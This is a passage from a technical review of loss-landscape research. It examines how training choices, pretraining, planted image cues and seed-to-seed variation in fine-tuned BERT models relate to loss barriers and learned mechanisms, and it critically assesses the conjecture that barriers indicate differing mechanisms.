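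Experiments on larger networks also suggest that solutions trained with different batch sizes can lie in the same connected region. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes VGG-16 networks trained with batch sizes of 100 and 4,000, and others that differ in optimiser, weight decay, initialisation or data augmentation. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) reports that searching for a curve between solutions still finds one after such changes. Kwok and colleagues suggest in their appendix that sharper minima might explain higher barriers with large batches, but they did not test this.

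### Warm-up, optimiser, weight decay and width

Warm-up means starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually. Since networks are most sensitive at the start, smaller steps then should help keep two copies together. Kwok and colleagues found that extending the warm-up of ResNet-20 from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer using Adam at a high learning rate, and found that ten epochs of warm-up cut the barrier from 2.86 to 0.23 percentage points.

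*A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* suggests that warm-up mainly limits how far the deeper layers move, and finds that freezing those layers has a similar effect. But in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), which tests networks designed to have fewer symmetries, varying the warm-up between 1 and 20 epochs made little difference to the barriers.

The choice of optimiser can have a much larger effect. Altıntaş and colleagues trained networks without activation functions on MNIST, using batches of 1,024. The table gives the barriers in percentage points of test error.

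| Layers | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

The two copies stayed in one basin at every depth when trained with SGD, but with Adam they separated once the network was deep enough, and a higher learning rate made this happen sooner. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to how Adam adapts its step size for each weight. Kwok and colleagues also found ResNet-20 less stable with Adam than with SGD, so the effect has support from two quite different kinds of network.

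The evidence on weight decay is as inconsistent as the evidence on batch size. Kwok and colleagues write in their main text that weight decay reduces stability, but in their appendix that it slightly increases stability, particularly just after initialisation. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant effect in their small networks.

Wider networks seem to be more stable. The most stable single setting that Kwok and colleagues tried was a wider, shallower ResNet, with 8 layers instead of 20 but about the same number of weights. The experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of depth, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that depth alone raises barriers. Width also helps when networks start from different random weights, as it did in *Git Re-Basin*.

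Combining the wide, shallow network with the longer warm-up made training more stable than either did alone, but a small change at initialisation still produced a barrier.

### Pretraining can help or hurt

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which are already well past the most sensitive period, so fine-tuned copies should stay in the same basin, as Neyshabur and colleagues found for image networks. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this for a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, changes of up to 1% produced barriers of 0.00, or at most 0.01 when the two datasets were swapped. A checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining gave barriers more like those of training from scratch.

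The copies moved apart during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from a late checkpoint, but there was still no barrier between them. The distance was about 39 whether the initial change was 0.001% or 0.1%. For ResNet-20, however, larger distances between copies went with higher barriers.

In language models, by contrast, longer pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT language models, at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps and fine-tuned them on five tasks. On two of the tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one text follows from another), fine-tuning from the final checkpoint gave the highest barriers.

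They suggest that the model may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. Their evidence is that the final checkpoint was less accurate on these tasks than the earlier ones before fine-tuning. But all these scores were between 44% and 54%, which is close to chance on tasks with two possible answers. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three, with 91% on QNLI against 89% and 84%. So on these tasks, longer pretraining made the model less stable but more accurate after fine-tuning.

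OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, showed the same trend when fine-tuned on school-level maths problems. Fine-tuning started from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, and the later checkpoints led to higher barriers. A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it, so the difference between the ResNets and BERT is not simply one between images and language. All of these fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, and nobody has yet shown why longer pretraining sometimes reduces stability.

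Sensitivity may also come and go during pretraining. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and made tiny changes at ten checkpoints. When the change came at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed on the most likely next token 27% of the time after 1,000 more steps. When the same change came at step 4,000, they disagreed only 1% to 1.5% of the time. The copies' losses never differed by more than 0.06.

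In two further runs from different seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. This is much later than in ResNet-20, where most of the sensitivity disappeared within the first 0.5% of training. Changes to Adam's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changes to the weights, so a copy with the same weights but different averages may already be set to train differently. Liu and colleagues measured predictions and distances but not barriers, so it is unclear whether their copies reached different basins.

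### Does a new basin mean a new algorithm?

These experiments measure loss, error, predictions on ordinary inputs and the similarity of representations. They do not test which input features the copies rely on or how the copies compute their answers, so they do not identify the algorithm that any copy has learned. Tests on unusual inputs, like those Juneja and colleagues ran on fine-tuned BERT models, would at least show whether the copies follow different rules.

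A high barrier is weak evidence on its own that two networks solve a task differently. The swapped |x| networks are one example, and the eight-layer networks of Altıntaş and colleagues are a larger one. Without activation functions, the eight layers together only multiply the pixels by a single matrix and add a constant. The loss is convex in that matrix and constant, so averaging them across the two copies could not raise the loss above the linear interpolation between the copies' losses. Averaging the copies layer by layer instead produced a barrier of 74 percentage points. The barrier therefore comes from how each copy divides the multiplication among its layers, and would exist even if both copies weighted every pixel in the same way.

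Angular CKA gives some reason to think that ResNet-20 copies in different basins differ in more than the order of their neurons. It does not show whether they rely on different image features or on the same features in different proportions.

Two copies in the same basin can still label test images differently. Fort and colleagues found that such copies disagreed less often than copies in different basins, and less often the later they had split. Frankle and colleagues made a similar count and found no relation between the number of disagreements and the barrier, except in networks they had pruned of most of their weights. In pruned ResNet-20 networks, the copies disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when a barrier separated them and on about 350 when none did. Better accuracy explains only part of that drop.

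It is unclear why the two groups disagree about unpruned networks, since both tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In either case, networks in the same basin did not necessarily make identical predictions.

Networks in the same basin can also differ in many ways. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained more than 300 copies of LeNet that ended up in the same basin. The copies differed in about as many independent directions as their number allowed, with no sign that the basin itself limited how many there could be.

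ResNet-50's basin was settled when the network still misclassified 55% of the test images, and further training cut that error to 24%. If the network learns one of two possible ways of recognising an object during that later period, two copies could learn different ways and still share a basin.

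## Models trained to rely on different cues

To test whether a barrier reflects a difference in mechanism, researchers need pairs of networks whose mechanisms they already know. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) made such pairs by adding an easy cue to one network's training images but not the other's.

### A definition based on changes to the input

Lubana and colleagues treat each image as the product of several independent settings, such as the object's shape, the background and the position of a mark. A unit intervention changes one setting and keeps the rest fixed. A network is invariant to the intervention if its average loss stays the same when that setting takes random values. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

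For example, repainting the backgrounds would not affect the shape classifier from the earlier sections but would make the colour classifier fail, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar. This turns the input-feature standard into a precise test. The result still depends on which settings are on the list, and it doesn't reflect how much a network relies on each cue. Two networks that use both shape and background count as the same even if one relies only slightly on the background and the other relies mostly on it.

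They also argue that testing one setting at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that an intervention never changes the network's predictions, even on images already altered by another. But the definition requires only that the loss on the dataset stays the same, and the difference matters when cues are redundant. Suppose three cues always agree in the training images and a network follows the majority. Randomising any one cue leaves its answers unchanged, so the network counts as invariant to all three, even though it relies entirely on them.

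### Images with planted cues

The experiments use three sets of images:

- CIFAR-10 pictures with a box of 3 × 3 pixels, whose position depends on the class.
- CIFAR-100 pictures with a similar box, whose colour gives the first digit of the class number and whose position gives the second.
- "Dominoes", in which each CIFAR-10 picture sits next to a picture of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST, with the same class number.

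Lubana and colleagues varied the share of training images that carried the cue, a box. Networks tend to rely on the box when it is available because it is much easier to detect than an aeroplane or a cat. The researchers then tested each network on four versions of the images. The table gives the accuracy expected of two extreme networks. In the last row, the "correct" answer is the class that the box indicates.

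| Test images | Network that relies only on the box | Network that relies only on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the right place | High | High |
| No box | Low | High |
| Box in a random place | Low | High |
| Box in the right place, random picture | High | Low |

### Curved paths but no straight ones

The main comparison is between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with boxes and another trained on the same images without them. Putting the box in a random place greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with boxes but did not change the accuracy of the other, so the two networks had different mechanisms.

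Lubana and colleagues looked for a quadratic path between them,

(1−t)²·A + 2t(1−t)·C + t²·B

where A and B are the two networks and C is the trained control point. They found such paths easily, both for ResNet-18 and for VGG-13. A simple low-loss curve can therefore lead from a network that relies on one cue to a network that relies on another.

The networks along the curve responded differently to the altered images. Lubana and colleagues use the term "mechanistic connectivity" only for paths where the loss also stays low on every altered version of the data. No path between these two networks could qualify, because the cue-reliant one already fails when the box is in a random place.

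They also state that a sufficiently overparameterised network always has a low-loss path between mechanistically dissimilar solutions, and that one extra neuron per layer is enough. They cite a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues for this, but that theorem connects only reordered copies of one solution. The claim therefore has to rest on Nguyen's theorem, which needs a far wider layer.

No low-loss straight line connected the two networks, even after activation matching. The experiment can't show whether the difference in mechanism caused this barrier, because it has no control pair, such as two cue-free networks trained from different seeds. Variance collapse can leave a barrier between ordinary networks even after matching, so two cue-free networks might have had one too.

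### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two trained solutions, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, the solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar. Equivalently, a straight low-loss line can always join mechanistically similar solutions after a suitable alignment.

The converse would be that mechanistically dissimilar solutions always have a barrier between them, so that a missing barrier shows a shared mechanism. This does not follow from the conjecture, and a linear model with two identical features shows that it is false. Let

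f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every training example and the target equals both. Any weights with w1 + w2 = 1 then fit the data perfectly. The model w = (1, 0) uses only the first feature, and w = (0, 1) uses only the second. Every point on the straight line between them has the form (1−t, t), and these weights still add up to 1, so the loss is zero all the way.

The two models are mechanistically dissimilar because each is invariant to changes in the feature the other uses. On the input (1, −1), the output along the line is 1−2t, which goes from 1 to −1. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, one can interpolate between any two solutions of a linear system, whatever features they use.

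The conjecture itself also has counterexamples in narrow networks. In their appendix, Lubana and colleagues analyse networks that average the outputs of N ReLU neurons. With a single input, such a network computes

f(x) = (1/N)·[max(0, w1·x) + … + max(0, wN·x)]

Suppose N = 4 and the target is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. If the initial weights are small, gradient descent with small steps increases each weight's magnitude without changing its sign. One run might start with one positive weight and end near (4, −4/3, −4/3, −4/3). Another might start with three positive weights and end near (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, −4).

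Both networks compute |x| for every input, so they respond identically to any change in the input. But one has one positive weight and the other has three, so no reordering of the neurons can match them. Even with the best order, the midpoint outputs only 2/3 at each training input, which gives a barrier of about 0.11. The conjecture could still hold if splitting one neuron's work among several were treated as another symmetry. In a wider network, the shares of positive and negative weights will usually be closer to equal and the barrier smaller, so the conjecture is more plausible for wide networks.

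### Mechanisms of similar complexity

Lubana and colleagues suggest that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected only if the mechanisms have similar complexity. They support this with artificial features that vary in how many boundaries a network needs to separate two classes. The simplest feature needs one boundary, while a more complex one, with K = 4, alternates between the classes in five bands and needs four.

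Their argument uses the averaging network above. Along a straight line in parameter space, a neuron's output for a given input changes linearly, except where the neuron switches on or off and its output bends upwards. All the output weights are positive, so these bends cannot cancel. The network's output can therefore stay constant only if each neuron is active for the same inputs at both ends. Lubana and colleagues argue that no reordering of the neurons can achieve this when the two networks use features of different complexity, so a barrier must remain.

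This result is a restricted version of the conjecture's converse, although the paper presents it as verifying the conjecture in a simple setting. It starts from a difference in mechanism and concludes that there is a barrier. It also depends on the output weights being fixed and positive. In an ordinary network, output weights can have either sign, so the bends can cancel.

Their experiment on these features is more informative because it includes the control pair that the image experiment lacks. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 examples. The label was predicted by only the simple feature in some runs, only the complex one in others, and both in the rest. When both were available, the network used only the simple one. Straight low-loss lines joined networks that relied on the same feature, although those using the complex feature needed reordering first. No such line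 joined networks that relied on different features, even after reordering.

Lubana and colleagues think two trained networks could in theory rely on different features of equal complexity and still be linearly connected, but that this is not feasible in practice because gradient descent would make both networks learn all the equally simple features. In the linear model with two identical features, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.5, 0.5), which uses both features, but from (0.5, −0.5) it reaches (1, 0), which uses only one. The argument therefore holds only if the initial weights are small or something else removes the influence of the starting point.

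Equally informative features can also differ in how easy they are to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on simple drawings in which several cues, including colour, shape and size, predicted the label perfectly. All three types relied much more on colour than on the other cues. With photographs of faces, they tended to rely on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. These rankings varied little across ten initialisations.

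If training on the same data usually leads networks to rely on the same cue, low-loss paths between ordinary runs, which most of the connectivity experiments in the earlier sections examine, may show only that networks with similar mechanisms are connected.

Scimeca and colleagues also report that solutions relying on preferred cues lie in flatter regions and occupy much more of parameter space. They prove that the set of solutions relying perfectly on one cue is disjoint from the set relying perfectly on another, because no network can follow both cues when they disagree. But disjoint sets need not have a barrier between them. For example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to two such sets, and the zero-loss line between them passes through models that use both features.

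### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

A fine-tuned network can be compared with the network whose weights it started from. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for another 100 epochs on images without cues. They repeated this with different initial learning rates and measured accuracy along the straight line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning.

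Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate produced no barrier on images with cues, and the network responded to the altered images much as it had before. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer depended on the cue. If every original training image had carried the cue, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, because these networks had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves and had to learn a new mechanism during fine-tuning.

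Training on clean data may leave a shortcut in place. A developer who checks the fine-tuned network only on clean images will not notice the shortcut, because the network can classify those images well and still follow the box whenever one is present.

In these runs, the barrier and the change of mechanism appeared together, which is the best evidence in the paper for a link between them. But a large learning rate could have caused both separately, since bigger steps can move a network out of its linear basin even if its mechanism stays the same. Fine-tuning at the same large rate on images that still contain the cue would help separate these explanations, but Lubana and colleagues do not report that control.

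### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier goes with a new mechanism, perhaps one can change a network's mechanism by forcing a barrier to form. Lubana and colleagues tried this with a method they call connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It minimises the sum of three terms:

- The ordinary loss on a small set of clean images, without cues.
- A barrier term, the average of |1 − L(t)|, where L(t) is the loss on images with cues at a random point on the line between the new network and the original one. This pushes the loss on the line towards 1.
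- An invariance term. For each class, it takes the network's average activity in the last hidden layer on images with cues and on clean images, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. The sum over all classes is divided by the number of classes.

They compared CBFT with ordinary fine-tuning and with two earlier methods, one that retrains only the last layer and one that retrains the last layer and then the whole network. Each method used 2,500 clean images. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images carried the cue.

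| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random picture, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then whole network | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

With a random cue, CBFT reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 23.6% for the better of the two ordinary fine-tuning runs. CBFT's accuracy was nearly the same whether the cue was absent, correct or random. When only the cue indicated the class, its accuracy fell to about the 10% expected from guessing.

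Lubana and colleagues removed the barrier term and the invariance term in turn to see how much each contributed. The table gives their results for networks originally trained on data in which 70% of the images carried the cue.

| Images | Terms | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random picture, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | No barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
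| CIFAR-10 | No invariance term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | All three | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | No barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | No invariance term | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Dominoes | All three | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |
| Dominoes | No barrier term | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| Dominoes | No invariance term | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |

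On CIFAR-10, removing the barrier term hardly changed accuracy with a random cue, though the network still gained accuracy from a correct one. On CIFAR-100, the barrier term accounted for most of the improvement, but even with the full method, the network was much more accurate with a correct cue than with none. CBFT therefore reduced reliance on the cue in every case but did not always eliminate it.

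These results support the conjecture less strongly than they seem to. The random points on the line are often close to the new network, so the barrier term also directly penalises that network for doing well on images with the cue. This probably explains the last row of the table, in which a correct cue lowers accuracy from 74.6% to 28.2%. Lubana and colleagues note that a network can produce the barrier by learning to give answers that contradict the cue, and they added the invariance term to prevent this.

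CBFT also interpolates between the two networks without first aligning their neurons. In principle, a network could satisfy the barrier term by reordering its neurons while keeping the old mechanism, as the swapped |x| networks show. The conjecture concerns barriers that remain after alignment, which the training loss does not test for.

### Limits of the planted-cue design

A small box is about the easiest cue one could add to a photograph, and recognising an object is much harder. If complexity matters as Lubana and colleagues suggest, a barrier should be most likely between models that rely on these two cues. Competing natural features, such as an animal's outline and the texture of its fur, may be closer in complexity. Lubana and colleagues propose using modern image generators to alter natural features and repeat the tests on more realistic data.

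The cue-reliant and cue-free networks also learned from different images, so the barrier between them could come from the data as well as the mechanism. Scimeca and colleagues had the same problem because, to get networks that relied on an unpopular cue, they trained them on images in which only that cue predicted the label.

Yunis got both kinds of network from the same images, each of which combines a handwritten digit with a CIFAR picture. The networks relied entirely on the digit at first, but came to rely heavily on the CIFAR picture instead over successive rounds of a modified form of gradient descent. Networks from early and late rounds would make a cleaner pair for a barrier test, because they rely on different cues despite having the same training images.

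Invariance, like any test of input features, gives little information about internal computation. The conjecture is also hard to test. Weight matching did not lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' copies of ResNet-20, and a defender of the conjecture could reply that the copies must respond differently to some untested setting. That may be true, but unless the settings are limited, no barrier can count against the conjecture.

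### Later uses of the conjecture

Some later papers describe the conjecture as an established result. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Lubana and colleagues with proving it, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that research has demonstrated it.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) applies the straight-line test to unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. The paper compares language models that had unlearned some material with models retrained without it. For all the unlearning methods except negative preference optimisation (NPO), measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line between the two models, even when both performed about equally well on the material they were meant to keep. Cheng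 and Amiri conclude that these methods work by a different mechanism from retraining.

This applies the test to more realistic tasks but does not validate it, since nobody had independent knowledge of the models' mechanisms. The straight lines between models were also drawn without first matching their neurons, so a barrier could have causes other than a difference in mechanism.

Cheng and Amiri also rely on the converse, treating a smooth line as a sign of a shared mechanism, but their own results show a problem with this. On measures of forgetting, they found smooth lines between gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, and every other method, and inferred that all the methods handle the forgotten material in a similar way. If a smooth line always meant a shared mechanism, NPO and its variant SimNPO would both share one with gradient ascent, and therefore with each other. But NPO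 and SimNPO differed on one of the same measures.

Models on a single low-loss curve also differed greatly. For one unlearning method, scores for memorised text and retained knowledge barely changed along the curve, while a measure of privacy leakage, whose ideal value is zero, ranged from −100 to +100.

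## Language models fine-tuned with different seeds

The planted-cue experiments compared networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, but those networks had learned from different images. With language models, researchers have fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then determined which rule each copy learned. If copies with different rules lie in different linear basins, differences in data or pretrained weights cannot be the reason.

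### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. To turn it into a classifier, researchers add a randomly initialized final layer, called the classifier head, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. One standard dataset is MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model classifies each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

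*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to catch shortcuts in such models. A model that relies on shared words (the lexical overlap shortcut) will wrongly predict that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on the same 526.

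On HANS, the copies' accuracy varied widely, mainly in one of the six categories, the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy in that category ranged from 5% to 55%. On its simplest pairs, which just swap subject and object, the range was 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that a network with few inductive biases is equally likely to reach. They did not measure the loss along paths between their models.

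### The convexity gap

Juneja and colleagues took the five fine-tuned copies with the best scores on the lexical-overlap pairs and the five with the worst, and measured the MNLI loss at steps of a tenth along the straight lines between them in parameter space. The loss stayed low between two good copies and between two bad ones. There was usually a loss barrier between a good copy and a bad one, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs dropped there too.

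To compare all 100 copies, they introduced a measure called the convexity gap. The ordinary barrier compares the loss along the line with the losses at its two ends. The convexity gap looks for the largest barrier on any part of the line:

CG(A, B) = max over all points P and Q on the line from A to B of barrier(P, Q)

Suppose the loss is 0.5 at A, falls to 0.3 a quarter of the way along, climbs back to 0.5 at the midpoint, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5 at B. It never exceeds 0.5, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.2 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The convexity gap suits their question, which was whether two models could descend to the same low point. They also prove that no two models in an ε-convex basin have a convexity gap above ε.

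They computed the gap for every pair of copies and applied spectral clustering, which places models with small gaps between them close together on a map, then divides the map into groups. The clustering used only the loss on MNLI, with no information from HANS.

### Two clusters on MNLI

The copies fell into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. On the lexical-overlap pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. None of the 12 scored above about 16%.

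A model's position between the two cluster centres also predicted its score. When Juneja and colleagues estimated the gaps from 256 examples, the correlation was −0.65 (the sign depends only on which cluster they measured from). The 512 examples used in the main analysis gave the same clusters and a stronger correlation. With the ordinary barrier height in place of the convexity gap, the correlation was only −0.49.

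They also tested whether sharpness could explain the scores, measuring it as the highest loss they could find by changing all of a model's weights very slightly. Sharpness predicted the scores much less well than the model's cluster did, so it probably isn't the main difference between the good copies and the bad ones.

Another HANS category tests for the shortcut of accepting any grammatical unit of the first sentence. The cluster that did worse on lexical overlap tended to do better on this category. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster use syntax and pick up syntactic shortcuts as a result. They considered whether the real difference was sensitivity to word position, but rejected this because a model's cluster poorly predicted its performance on a third shortcut, which accepts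 any unbroken run of words from the first sentence.

These descriptions are only approximate. A model that accepted the second sentence whenever all its words appeared in the first would also fail the grammar items, because "The artist slept" uses only words from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The models in the smaller cluster must therefore be more selective. They may respond to how much of the first sentence the second repeats, which is nearly all of it in the doctor example and about half in this one, but nobody has tested this.

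The models in the larger cluster don't use word order reliably either. They average 30% on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%, so they still rely on lexical overlap most of the time. They rely on this shortcut less than the models in the other cluster, which is a more accurate description than Juneja and colleagues' term, "generalizing". The change between clusters is also gradual, since models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those on the other side.

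### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more tasks. For one, they fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on QQP, a set of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The out-of-distribution test, PAWS-QQP, rearranges the words of a question in ways that may change its meaning, such as turning "flights from Rome to Oslo" into "flights from Oslo to Rome".

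For CoLA, they fine-tuned 48 copies to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". The examples come from linguistics papers, and the out-of-distribution test sentences come from a different set of papers.

The table gives the average score of each cluster. The last column divides the difference by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

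| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| MNLI, lexical overlap in HANS | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP, ordinary | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| QQP, rearranged words | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, ordinary | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
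| CoLA, other papers | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

(The F1 score balances missed duplicates against false alarms. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.)

Models fine-tuned on QQP also formed distinct clusters, and a model's cluster predicted its score on rearranged questions. But those scores differ by only 0.012, which is far too little to suggest that models in one cluster follow word order and models in the other ignore it.

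On CoLA, the smaller "cluster" is a single model. It accounted for all the substantial gaps and had the best score of all 48 models on sentences from other papers. A randomly chosen model would have a 1 in 48 chance of ranking first, so this is suggestive, but one model can't establish a pattern. Juneja and colleagues had switched to a different training program for CoLA because it gave more pronounced barriers. That program apparently gave every copy the same initial classifier head, so differences in data order alone were enough for one run to end up outside the main cluster.

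### A different rule, or just a worse model?

In both MNLI and QQP, the models in the smaller cluster were also slightly worse at the ordinary task. They could be weaker models overall, which would explain their poor scores on unusual inputs.

Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS than on ordinary MNLI pairs. The best of the 12 models was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on lexical overlap and 1.0 below it on ordinary accuracy. The difference is small, and the averages in the table support the sceptic's view, since the clusters are 2.5 standard deviations apart on ordinary accuracy and 1.9 on HANS. However, Juneja and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the same validation set they used to find the clusters, which may exaggerate the link between accuracy and cluster.

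Their better argument is that the smaller cluster tends to do better on the grammar items. If it were just worse overall, it should do worse on every kind of unusual input. So the MNLI clusters probably do reflect different rules. The case for QQP is weak, because ordinary performance separates those clusters far more clearly than the rearranged questions do, and Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters.

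Another possible explanation is that the convexity gap merely reflects how far apart two models' weights are. Clustering the models by this distance, without measuring loss, produced clusters about as clear as the gap did, and these clusters also predicted the HANS scores well. However, Juneja and colleagues found that distance and gap were related differently within clusters than between them, so distance alone does not determine the gap. They leave open whether distance is more closely tied to the rule than the gap is.

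### How runs settle into a cluster

Juneja and colleagues examined the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models in the smaller cluster that lay close to the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on. Longer training would therefore move some models out of the smaller cluster but make others more fixed in their rule, at least over the length of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

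The initial classifier head seems to partly determine which cluster a model ends up in. Juneja and colleagues first trained the head with the rest of BERT frozen, then trained the whole model. The first stage is a convex problem, so every run should begin the second stage with nearly the same head. Gaps between the MNLI models shrank, and the clusters disappeared apart from a slight outlier. However, the scores on lexical overlap shifted only slightly. If the clusters were the main cause of the variation in those scores, removing them should have had a larger effect.

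RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different training objective. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on lexical overlap and showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. So barriers of this size can occur between language models that don't cluster by the rule they learned. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT's clusters may be a sign of too little pretraining. However, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable in the perturbation tests on MultiBERT and OLMo, which is a reason to be cautious about that explanation.

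### Separate linear basins in one connected region

The clusters are separated only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a model from one cluster and a model from the other along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The two models therefore lie in one connected region of low loss, like the pairs of image networks that relied on different planted cues.

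The loss on the lexical-overlap pairs rose to a peak between the ends of this curve. On the straight line, the MNLI loss had a peak but the loss on the lexical-overlap pairs did not. Training thus finds the better models at the ends, even though a path of equally low MNLI loss connects them to many networks that rely more heavily on the shortcut.

To test whether the clusters were an accident of neuron order, Juneja and colleagues applied the methods of *Git Re-Basin* to the neurons within each attention head. The best match they found left every neuron where it was, though they acknowledge that a better ordering may exist. This test may be weak evidence for fine-tuned models, because all the copies start from the same weights and usually stay close to them. A method that minimises the distance between weights is therefore almost bound to leave the neurons in place, whether or not another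 order would give a lower barrier.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examines the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 MNLI models on lexical overlap. It joins the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another and measures the combined model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. The combined model should have low accuracy if the two original models use their neurons for different jobs.

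Joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another nearly always worked within each group. It also worked between the groups, but accuracy fell significantly when the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. The models therefore seem to process sentences in much the same way through most of the network and differ only near the end.

Centred kernel alignment, which ignores neuron order, also distinguished the two groups only in the later layers. That makes it unlikely that reordered neurons are the whole explanation. (The paper's text has the score between groups as *higher* than the score within them, which by its own definition would mean greater similarity. It presumably refers to dissimilarity, since its conclusion is that the groups differ.)

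Of the comparisons in the BERT studies, this one comes closest to comparing internal computation. It shows where the groups diverge, but not what steps the later layers perform. Brown and colleagues also chose the models with the most extreme scores, and the rest may fall in between.

### Why fine-tuned image models looked different

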